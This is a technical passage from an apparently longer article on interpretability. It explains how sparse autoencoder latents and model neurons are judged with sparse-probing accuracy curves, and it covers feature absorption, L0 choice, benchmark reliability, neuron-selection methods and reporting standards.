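When features are in superposition, a larger set of learned units might separate them better than the layer's neurons do. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find such units. Researchers now judge them with the same accuracy curves, except that k is the number of learned units instead of neurons.

### How an SAE works

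Researchers train an SAE on the activations of one layer of a language model and leave the model itself unchanged. The SAE's encoder turns the list of activations x into a much longer list h, and its decoder rebuilds x from h:

h = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec

The entries of h are the SAE's latents. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the latents. The penalty pushes most latents to zero. Some newer designs drop it and keep only the largest latents.

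L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B turns 2,304 activations into 16,000 or 65,000 latents, of which perhaps 20 to 200 are active.

Most of these SAEs read the residual stream, where accuracy should rise slowly with the number of raw coordinates. In an ideal SAE, every feature would have a dedicated latent, so the curve for a single feature would be flat from k = 1.

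### Accuracy at k = 1 as a quality score

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers have mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) object in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active latent per input and still explain nothing, because it could have a separate latent for every possible input.

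Their benchmark therefore scores SAEs in eight ways, one of which is sparse probing. For each concept, the benchmark ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear probe on the top k. The original tasks cover people's professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics.

The team reports k = 1, 2 and 5 but focuses on k = 1, because an SAE is easiest to interpret when each concept corresponds to one latent. They include the larger values because a concept may be spread over several latents.

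Gurnee and colleagues used the curve to study how a model's existing neurons encode a feature, whereas SAEBench uses it to evaluate the SAE, which scores lower if no single latent matches a predefined concept. An SAE with a perfect latent for each of five sports would score only 60% on "athlete" at k = 1, for the same reason that perfect sport neurons would.

Which SAE looks best can also depend on the score used. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs and found that the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on its own, did best on sparse probing even though its reconstructions were slightly less accurate than those of other designs.

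### Logistic regression on the raw activations

An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it can't add information about the input. It could still help a probe by replacing thousands of meaningless coordinates with a few meaningful ones, especially when training examples are scarce or mislabelled. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from detecting two-word phrases to recognising front-page headlines.

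They compared SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 latents, with logistic regression on all the raw activations and with four other standard methods, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, then checked whether including SAE probes among the candidates improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them also gave no average gain when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. In direct comparisons, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets.

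This result shows that a high score on latents is weak evidence that the SAE found something a simpler method would have missed. The SAE may still have concentrated the concepts, since a dense probe has far more inputs than a probe on 16 latents.

Single latents also scored well for the wrong reasons. One had an AUC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human text, but it fires mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another had an AUC of 0.78 for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, although it responds to strings of numbers. A third detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. It responds to the English words but not their French equivalent, so its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French.

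Having few weights was an advantage in one case. The team suspected that a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many errors, and a vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression. All three had been trained on the faulty labels, and the single latent probably had the least capacity to fit the errors.

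### Partly random SAEs

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents might contain a good detector for almost anything, even if training had taught it nothing about the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They froze the decoder in one version, let the decoder directions move only slightly in another, and froze the encoder weights in the third, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

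At k = 1, the partly random SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.69 on the SAEBench tasks, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The team concludes that a large dictionary alone can inflate the score, since some latents will match a concept by chance.

Unlike the lucky test scores that can favour mixture-of-experts models, this chance match would persist in new data, because a random direction can carry real information about a concept. These SAEs had 73,728 latents for 2,304 activations. The cosine similarity between a random direction and a concept's direction is typically about 0.02, but the best of 73,728 random directions should reach about 0.09.

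But the three versions are not equally strong tests. A sparse probe reads only the latents, which the encoder produces, so freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) confirmed that the decoder is irrelevant to the probe's score by shuffling its directions among the latents. This barely changed the score at k = 5 (from 0.858 to 0.857), although it ruined the SAE's results on tasks that use the decoder.

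The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer comparison. At an L0 of 225, it scored 0.65 at k = 1, against 0.70 for the fully trained SAE. Guessing scores 0.50, so random encoder directions account for three quarters of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. Chanin found a similar share at k = 5, where an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 and a trained SAE with the same L0 scored 0.858. Training does improve the latents as detectors, but comparing them with guessing overstates the improvement.

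### Neurons against transcoders

The model's own neurons are the more demanding baseline. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 tasks on the neurons and transcoders of eight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Transcoders are the learned stand-ins for MLP layers from the phrase experiments. Because these models' neurons can take large values of either sign, the researchers treated each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate units. They write that they also sparsified the neurons by keeping only the strongest on each token, but they describe the neurons as dense in the caption to their results.

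At k = 1, the neurons had a higher average AUC than the learned features in all eight models. The gap ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to a tie, to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B. A fuller set of results, which uses the layer with the best test score for each task, has higher values for both neurons and learned features. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the neurons scored 0.877 and the transcoder 0.849 at k = 1. The gap was smaller at k = 16, where they scored 0.919 and 0.907.

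The transcoder should have benefited from its larger dictionary, which has about 13 features for every half-neuron in Gemma 3 4B. The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently the two-word phrases, for which high neuron scores are misleading anyway.

Part of the explanation may be that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the transcoder's features closely matched a single neuron in both the direction that activates them and the direction they write to the output. These features accounted for 64% of all feature activations. A transcoder that largely reproduces the neurons has limited room to improve on them for broad concepts.

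### One letter, two latents

An SAE can also change the shape of the curve. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a feature with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the residual stream at the word itself. For each letter, they compared a logistic regression probe with probes on 1 to 15 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

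In one SAE for the first layer, two latents detect the letter L. One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". A probe that uses only one of them misses many L-words, so F1 jumps when k goes from 1 to 2. The team calls this feature splitting. The curve for N in the same SAE is nearly flat. The team counts a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they picked after inspecting cases like L, where F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

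Feature splitting does little harm, because a person can easily find and name both latents. It produces the same kind of curve as a union such as "athlete", although with splitting the division may come from the SAE.

### A missing word

The other failure is harder to notice, and the team's main example is the letter S:

1. An SAE for layer 3 has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 is 0.81.
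2. The latent doesn't fire on "short", although the logistic regression probe classifies the word correctly and the model can name its first letter.
3. A different latent, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder direction includes a small part of the "starts with S" direction. The cosine similarity is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction as the main latent would have.
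4. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the team first removed the S part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The team calls this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. It happens because "short" always starts with S. An SAE with separate latents for the letter and the word has to activate both, but if one latent's direction combines the two, the SAE can rebuild the same activations with a single active latent.

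Absorption also lowers the training penalty. Suppose both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles, and decoder directions have length 1. The values of two separate latents add up to 2, whereas one latent along the combined direction needs a value of only √2, or about 1.41. The rebuilt activations are identical, so training favours absorption.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both.

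In that experiment the general feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so the general latent missed a fifth of its positives. With perfect precision, its F1 would be 0.89 at k = 1, and a second latent would raise it to 1, which would count as a split. In real SAEs, however, the absorbing latents often respond to little more than one word. Starting from the same F1 of 0.89, a second latent would have to recover about 5% of all S-words to raise F1 by the threshold of 0.03. "Short" makes up far less than that, so the curve would rise in steps too small to count as splits.

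The team therefore looked for absorption directly. They took the words that the logistic regression probe got right but all of a letter's latents missed, then counted those where one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and consider their count an underestimate. Wider SAEs and those with a lower L0 had more of it.

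### The wrong L0

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE matched logistic regression.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that each layer has a correct L0, equal to the number of true features active on an average input. If an SAE's L0 is lower, some active features get no latent, and to compensate, training mixes those features into the latents that do fire.

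A small calculation shows what gets mixed in. Take a latent that fires with a value of 1 exactly when feature A is present, in an SAE that has no latent available for feature B. Both features have strength 1. The constant that gives the smallest squared error is the average activation when A is absent, and the best direction for the latent is the difference between the averages with and without A. That direction equals

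A + (P(B given A) − P(B without A)) × B.

If B occurs in 40% of the inputs with A and 10% of those without it, the latent's direction includes 0.3 times B's direction. If B occurs in 5% of the inputs with A and 20% of those without it, the latent's direction includes −0.15 times B's direction. B is left out only if it is uncorrelated with A. The same calculation applies when the dictionary is too narrow to include B, and researchers call the resulting mixing feature hedging.

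Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial data with five features, an average of two active at a time. They started an SAE from the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When the first feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of the first feature. When it tended to occur without them, the latents gained a negative component. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry could acquire a negative component of Harry Potter in this way.

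With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 reconstructed the activations with a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct SAE. Training at an L0 of 5 produced mixed latents throughout the SAE, whereas an L0 of 18 mixed some latents but left many others correct. SAEs that started with too high an L0 and moved to the right one recovered the true features, but those that started too low did not fully recover.

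Mixing can lower the score at k = 1 even though a probe doesn't use the decoder, because the encoder usually learns similar mixtures. Suppose a latent's encoder also includes 0.3 of each of four correlated features. The latent's input is 1 when only its own feature is present and 1.2 when only the other four are, so no threshold can accept the first case and reject the second. A probe with more latents could subtract the other features' latents, if those are less mixed. A badly chosen L0 can therefore make the score rise gradually with k, which looks like a distributed code.

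Evidence from real models fits this account. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while width hardly mattered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right L0 without labels by measuring how much an SAE's decoder directions overlap on average, since latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In their artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one with the best sparse probing performance. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

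A difference between two SAE designs at k = 1 may therefore come from L0 alone. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 before comparing them.

### How reliable the score is

In May 2026, Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, published an audit of its scores. The audit covered the original sparse probing tasks and a later version of the benchmark that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin first tested whether the scores were repeatable by evaluating one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed.

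| Tasks | k | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 113 tasks | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 tasks | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column applies when a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each. Its values are about 3.93 times the standard deviation, which allows for noise in both scores and for the small number of seeds.

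By this standard, many differences at k = 1 on the original tasks mean little. The gap of 0.03 between fully trained and partly random SAEs is slightly below the threshold, although Korznikov and colleagues reduced noise by averaging over three seeds. Two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, one with 16,000 latents and one with 65,000, both scored 0.763 at k = 1 on the 113 tasks, although the smaller one had seemed clearly better on the original tasks, with 0.756 against 0.722.

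Similar SAEs are even harder to rank. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting and ranked them by their scores on the original tasks. The rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, so the choice of k could reverse which SAEs appear better. However, this figure comes from one training run of each SAE, and two random rankings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower three times in eight. It is therefore better evidence of noise than of a real difference between the rankings at small and large k.

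Repeating the training with three seeds supports that reading. At k = 1 on the original tasks, a different SAE scored best with each seed. The setting that varied between the SAEs explained only 5% of the variance in the scores, while the training seed explained 71%. On the 113 tasks, the setting explained 27%, enough to rule out chance. The score on this larger set was the most reliable of the benchmark's quality scores that Chanin examined, apart from measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

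### Synthetic data with known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed it could represent roughly the 4,096 most frequent features.

The measure of true recovery pairs each latent's decoder direction with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. A perfect SAE scores 1, and the trained SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79. But probes with k = 16 detected single features that the SAEs could learn with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE. By combining 16 latents, a probe can detect a frequent feature almost perfectly even if no latent's direction exactly matches the feature's.

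Chanin made the tasks harder with Boolean mixtures, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both present". These imitate human concepts that don't correspond to a single feature. For example, "starts with L" may be the union of a lowercase L feature and a capital L feature. The table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and true recovery across the 35 SAEs, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

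| What the probe must detect | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature within the SAE's reach | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of features within reach | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Mixture of features within and beyond reach | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One feature beyond reach | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mixture of features beyond reach | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

A small k is better for ranking SAEs on single features, because at k = 16 they all score near the maximum. A larger k is better for mixtures, since even a perfect SAE would need two or three latents to detect one. At k = 1, the score on a mixture depends partly on how well a single component predicts the whole mixture.

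The features the SAE doesn't represent were a control, since a good score on one of them would be a warning sign. Their correlations were low, as they should be, but in two variants of the data, one with more frequent features and one with more variable strengths, the correlation for single features of this kind was about 0.7 at k = 16. Chanin suggests that in these variants probes can detect the missing features through latents for related ones.

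Korznikov and colleagues set a harder recovery test, with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. One recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Human concepts that make good probing tasks also tend to be common, so probes may mostly test the features that SAEs recover best.

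### What belongs to the SAE and what to the model

A high score at k = 1 shows that the SAE has a latent whose activation separates the two classes in that dataset, which gives researchers a latent to examine first. The score doesn't establish that the latent represents the labelled feature, as the latent for punctuation shows, or that the latent fires on every example, as the latent for S shows.

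A curve over SAE latents is weaker evidence about the model. The "short" experiment is the clearest case, because it compared how the model uses a feature with how the SAE represents it. The model named the first letter of "short" using the same S direction that logistic regression had found for S-words in general. The SAE assigned that direction to one latent for most S-words and to another for "short". A curve over latents would show the feature split across several latents, although the model treats it as one direction. Another SAE trained on the same activations, with a different width or L0, could split it differently.

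The reverse inference, from a good latent to a dedicated neuron, is also unsafe. Frozen random encoders scored 0.65 at k = 1, but that isn't evidence that the model has units matching those random directions. In the residual stream, a good latent implies only that the information is present and easy to read, which logistic regression on the raw activations can usually show with less compute.

Latents that reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary are better evidence about the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with different random seeds and looked for features with a close match in another run. In dictionaries of about a million features, only about 22,000 had such a match, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. A latent that copies a neuron does correspond to something in the model, and a probe on that neuron can confirm the score. For other latents, researchers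 could repeat the k = 1 probe on SAEs with several seeds, widths and values of L0, then switch off the best latent in each and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way.

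## How the choice of k changes the verdict

To draw an accuracy curve, a researcher has to decide how to select the neurons, which values of k to report and which score to plot. Each choice can change the conclusion, even when the activations stay the same.

Gurnee and colleagues compared ways of picking neurons for k from 1 to 8. The table gives F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and features, with the best layer chosen for each combination.

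| How the k neurons are chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Gain from k = 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference of averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.058 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.088 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.071 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.182 |

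An L1 probe is a linear probe trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which drives most of them to zero. It scores lowest of the three deliberate methods at the smallest k and highest at the largest, so its score rises about 50% more than that of the difference of averages. The "optimal" search doesn't always score highest because it considered only 50 neurons per layer and stopped after a minute.

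The team stresses that the deliberate methods of selecting neurons perform similarly, and the choice of method hardly matters for finding a good neuron. It matters more for anyone who uses the slope of accuracy against k to measure how widely a feature is spread.

Random neurons do surprisingly well. Given the share of positives in each dataset, always answering "yes" would average an F1 of about 0.33, and one random neuron scores nearly halfway between that and the best neuron. But according to the paper, every experiment began by keeping the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of averages. If this experiment did too, the "random" neurons came from the top sixteenth of each layer in the largest model, and neurons drawn from the whole layer would do worse.

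### Why selection methods disagree

One reason is that a layer can contain copies of the same neuron. Suppose a layer has eight identical neurons with d = 2 and twelve others with d = 1 and independent noise, where d is the separation between the classes in units of the neuron's noise. Ranking neurons one at a time puts all eight copies at the top, although seven of them add nothing. A method that keeps only one copy selects from the other twelve neurons next.

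| k | Accuracy, neurons ranked one at a time | Accuracy, one copy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 84% | 91% |
| 8 | 84% | 95% |
| 16 | 96% | 98% |

Stopping at k = 8 would show a flat curve with one method, suggesting a single important neuron, and a steady climb with the other, suggesting a distributed code. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes the same problem for rankings by mutual information. Two redundant neurons both get high importance, although either could replace the other. These rankings can also miss neurons that are informative only in combination.

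Copies may explain why the L1 curve is steeper in the table, but the pattern doesn't always hold. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison on data with correlated concepts, where the L1 probe did better at small k and the difference of averages generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10.

How neurons are ranked can also determine what kind of neuron a study finds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons that respond most strongly to numbers of a particular size. Ranking by linear correlation found none, because such a neuron's response rises and then falls as the number grows. A ranking that made no assumption about the shape of the response found many in Llama, Phi and Mistral models.

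The same audit ablated neurons selective for Chinese and for English in 17 models. Ablating each set clearly damaged its own language more than the other in only five models. Which language appeared localised, and how cleanly, depended on the measure of importance.

### One neuron from a crowd

Reporting only the score at k = 1 can make one of many interchangeable neurons look like a single dedicated neuron. Fifty copies of a detector produce the same accuracy curve as one, and a probe trained with an L1 penalty leaves out the other 49.

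An L1 penalty can make a probe drop a neuron that carries the same information as one it keeps. Suppose neuron B is a copy of neuron A, except that its activations are 2% smaller. The probe needs a weight of 1 on A, or about 1.02 on B, to produce the same output. The L1 penalty is 1 if the probe uses only A, 1.02 if it uses only B, and in between if it uses both, so training keeps A and drops B. A penalty on squared weights favours keeping both, as in the part-of-speech probes.

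Cavus and colleagues used this difference to test the hallucination neurons. They trained a second probe with a penalty on squared weights and took as many of its top-ranked neurons as the L1 probe had chosen. The two lists shared one neuron out of ten for trivia questions, two out of eight for biomedical questions and none out of four for web-search questions. The L1 probe's neurons did predict hallucination, but an equally reasonable penalty would have singled out mostly different neurons.

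This comparison is one of five steps the team proposes for checking any claim that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour. The other four are to look for correlated neurons outside the chosen set, resample the data, intervene on random neurons for comparison, and repeat the selection on other datasets and models.

The protocol's thresholds, such as a correlation of 0.7, are rules of thumb, as the team says. A high correlation doesn't prove that two neurons are copies. Two excellent detectors with d = 4 and independent errors have a correlation of 0.8 on balanced data because both respond to the feature. Measuring the correlation separately within each class would remove this effect. The hallucination neurons are mostly much weaker detectors, so their high correlations probably do reflect shared noise.

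### Delete, refit and repeat

A more direct way to look for substitutes is to delete the chosen neuron from the probe's inputs, select another from the rest of the layer, fit a new probe and see whether accuracy falls. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeating this to list all the important neurons, because a search for the smallest set may miss redundant ones.

Refitting is essential, because a probe with its old weights would lose accuracy even if another neuron could take the deleted one's place.

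It also helps to fit two probes after each deletion, one on the best remaining neuron and one on all the remaining neurons. The table shows the results for four layers in the Gaussian model. The noise is independent except between exact copies.

| Layer | Best neuron | Best remaining neuron | All remaining neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with d = 4, the rest uninformative | 98% | 50% | 50% |
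| Fifty exact copies of a neuron with d = 4 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| One neuron with d = 4 and 1,000 with d = 0.126 | 98% | 53% | 98% |
| Sixteen neurons with d = 1 | 69% | 69% | 97% |

At k = 1, the top three layers have the same probe accuracy. Deleting each layer's best neuron distinguishes the layer with copies of that neuron from the other two, and a probe on all the remaining neurons distinguishes those two from each other. In the third layer, one neuron is clearly special and detects the feature well, but it isn't the only place where the layer stores the feature, because the other neurons together carry enough information to replace it.

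With fifty copies, accuracy would hold for 49 deletions and collapse at the fiftieth, so the number of deletions needed to cause the collapse estimates the number of copies. With near-copies of varying quality, accuracy would decline gradually, and a reasonable rule is to count deletions until the loss of accuracy exceeds the sampling error.

Removing neurons from a probe's input shows where the information is available, but not whether the model uses it. A probe restricted to one layer will also miss copies of that information in other layers.

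### What a large k hides

Large values of k cause the opposite mistake, because readers of a study that reports accuracy only at k = 16 can't tell whether the feature is encoded by one dedicated neuron or by sixteen weaker ones.

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase experiments, the best single neuron in one early layer of Gemma 3 4B had an average AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.985 for the best single transcoder feature. Using eight of each raised the scores to 0.987 and 0.995, shrinking the gap from 0.131 to 0.008, although the transcoder's features matched their phrases far more often than the neurons did. They warn that sparse probing can give high accuracy even when the chosen unit doesn't represent the concept.

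Whether it seems to matter which neurons are chosen also depends on k. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) detects factual hallucinations using 4 to 256 neurons and compares each chosen set with 250 random sets from the same layers. On trivia questions, the chosen neurons beat the random average at every size and in every model. But a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal, so the paper treats its chosen neurons as an efficient summary and does not claim that only they carry the information.

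*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for grammaticality. The study used an L1 probe to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the entries in a model's hidden states (the residual stream, not neurons), trained a new probe on those entries, and compared it with probes trained on 30 random sets of the same size. Random sets did well, but the advantage of the selected sets grew as the sets shrank, down to about ten entries. A study that tested only the largest sets would have described the signal as diffuse, while one that tested only the smallest would have emphasised a few especially informative entries.

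What a given k tests also depends on layer width. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that a random subset of a layer's neurons can be enough for downstream tasks, but only when the layer is wide enough to hold redundant information. A fixed k, such as 128, is therefore a different test in a layer of 512 neurons than in one of 16,384.

### Averages over features

Published curves often average over a set of features, and the average can have a shape that no individual curve has. This can happen when half of the features each have a dedicated neuron with d = 4 and the other half are each spread over sixteen neurons, each with d = 1.

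| k | Dedicated half | Distributed half | Average | A feature with one neuron at d = 2 and twelve at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 69% | 83% | 84% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 91% | 91% |
| 8 | 98% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| 16 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The average is almost identical to the curve in the last column, which describes a feature with one fairly good neuron and a dozen others that add accuracy, but no feature in the collection is like that. The average of 0.832 at k = 1 in the comparison of selection methods is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from many features with good neurons or from a mixture of excellent and poor ones. Plotting a faint line for each feature behind the average would resolve the ambiguity.

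### Cut-off rules

Researchers often reduce a curve to one number, such as the smallest k at which the probe comes close to full accuracy. That number depends heavily on what counts as close. Here are four common or plausible rules, applied first to the feature from the last column above and then to two others. All three features have a full accuracy of 98%.

| Rule | One neuron at d = 2, twelve at d = 1 | One at d = 3, 28 at d = 0.5 | Four at d = 2 |
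|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single neuron | 84% | 93% | 84% |
| Smallest k reaching 90% of full accuracy | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest k reaching 90% of the gain over guessing | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Smallest k within one percentage point of full accuracy | 11 | 20 | 4 |

The first feature needs 3, 6 or 11 neurons, depending on the rule. The rule also changes which of the other two features is more concentrated, because a lenient rule mostly measures the best neuron and a strict rule mostly measures the tail of weaker ones. By either 90% rule, the feature with one strong neuron and 28 weak ones is more concentrated than the feature with four good neurons. By the one-point rule, it is five times as spread out as the other.

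A percentage of full accuracy is also a strange target when guessing gives 50% accuracy, because a probe in these examples could reach half of full accuracy without reading any neurons.

Strict rules are also sensitive to noise. The eleventh neuron of the first feature raises accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.6 points, so a different test set could easily move the cut-off by a neuron or two.

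### F1, accuracy and log loss

F1 also depends on the share of positive examples, p. A probe that labels everything positive scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when half of the examples are positive and 0.33 when a fifth are.

The share of positives also changes the shape of the curve. For sixteen independent neurons, each with d = 1, and a threshold kept halfway between the classes, F1 on balanced data is 0.69 at k = 1, 0.84 at k = 4 and 0.98 at k = 16. When 11% of the examples are positive, as in the language datasets, F1 is 0.33, 0.54 and 0.90. One neuron therefore reaches 71% of the k = 16 score on the balanced data but only 37% on the imbalanced data.

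Gurnee and colleagues checked their results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives, and found largely the same pattern. Resampling every test set to the same proportion of positive examples would make the curves easier to compare.

Log loss also depends on the probe's confidence, so it can keep improving after accuracy has stopped. At d = 1, the ideal probe is right 99.87% of the time with 36 neurons and 99.997% of the time with 64. On 1,000 test examples, that is about one mistake compared with none. Yet the expected log loss falls from 0.0038 to 0.00009, a factor of about 40. The other 28 neurons widen the margin between the classes, so they still reduce log loss substantially even though 36 are enough for accuracy.

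Both answers are valid. Accuracy is the right score for finding how many neurons a classifier needs, while log loss is better for finding how many neurons help to separate the classes. However, log loss also depends on how well calibrated the probe's probabilities are.

### A procedure for reporting

A probe score means little unless readers know which inputs it covers. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes a standard for a related method, which averages each neuron's activation over many prompts. To study Python's "for" loop, for example, Wilam generates prompts that contain the loop and prompts in which "for" appears in a comment, a string or another grammatical role. Variable names, nesting and length vary at the rates found in a large collection of code. Wilam measures each neuron's activation in units of its normal spread over a separate set of ordinary code.

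Wilam draws the prompts twice and uses the difference between the two results as a measure of noise. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the results by a median of 2.34 times that amount, so the choice of inputs mattered more than random sampling. Before anyone interprets the results, shuffling the labels must make the effect disappear, and two halves of the same set must not appear to differ.

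Accuracy curves could meet a similar standard:

1. State in advance what counts as the feature, where the positives and negatives come from, and which selection method, score and cut-off will decide the result.
2. Choose neurons and layers without using the test set.
3. Plot the whole curve for each feature, using one method that ranks neurons separately and one that avoids redundant neurons.
4. On the same axes, plot the curves for random neurons, random mixtures of neurons and shuffled labels.
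5. Give the share of positives, and report log loss alongside F1 or accuracy.
6. Run the chosen neurons on ordinary text and report their precision at the feature's natural frequency.
7. Delete the best neuron, select and refit, and repeat until accuracy falls.

The results then support different conclusions. Each row assumes that the probe clearly beats the one trained on shuffled labels.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
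|---|---|
| High at k = 1, precise on ordinary text, and the best remaining neuron is much worse | The layer has one neuron that is dedicated to the feature, as far as the tested text shows |
| High at k = 1, precise on ordinary text, and the best remaining neuron is as good | The layer has several interchangeable detectors |
| High at k = 1 but imprecise on ordinary text | The neuron separates the two classes in the dataset but isn't dedicated to the feature |
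| Slow rise, well above random neurons, with one chosen neuron firing on each positive | The label is probably a union of narrower features |
| Slow rise, well above random neurons, with the chosen neurons firing together | The feature is either an intersection of simpler features or a distributed code, and superposition needs separate evidence |
| Slow rise, with random neurons almost as good | The information is widely spread and the chosen neurons aren't special |
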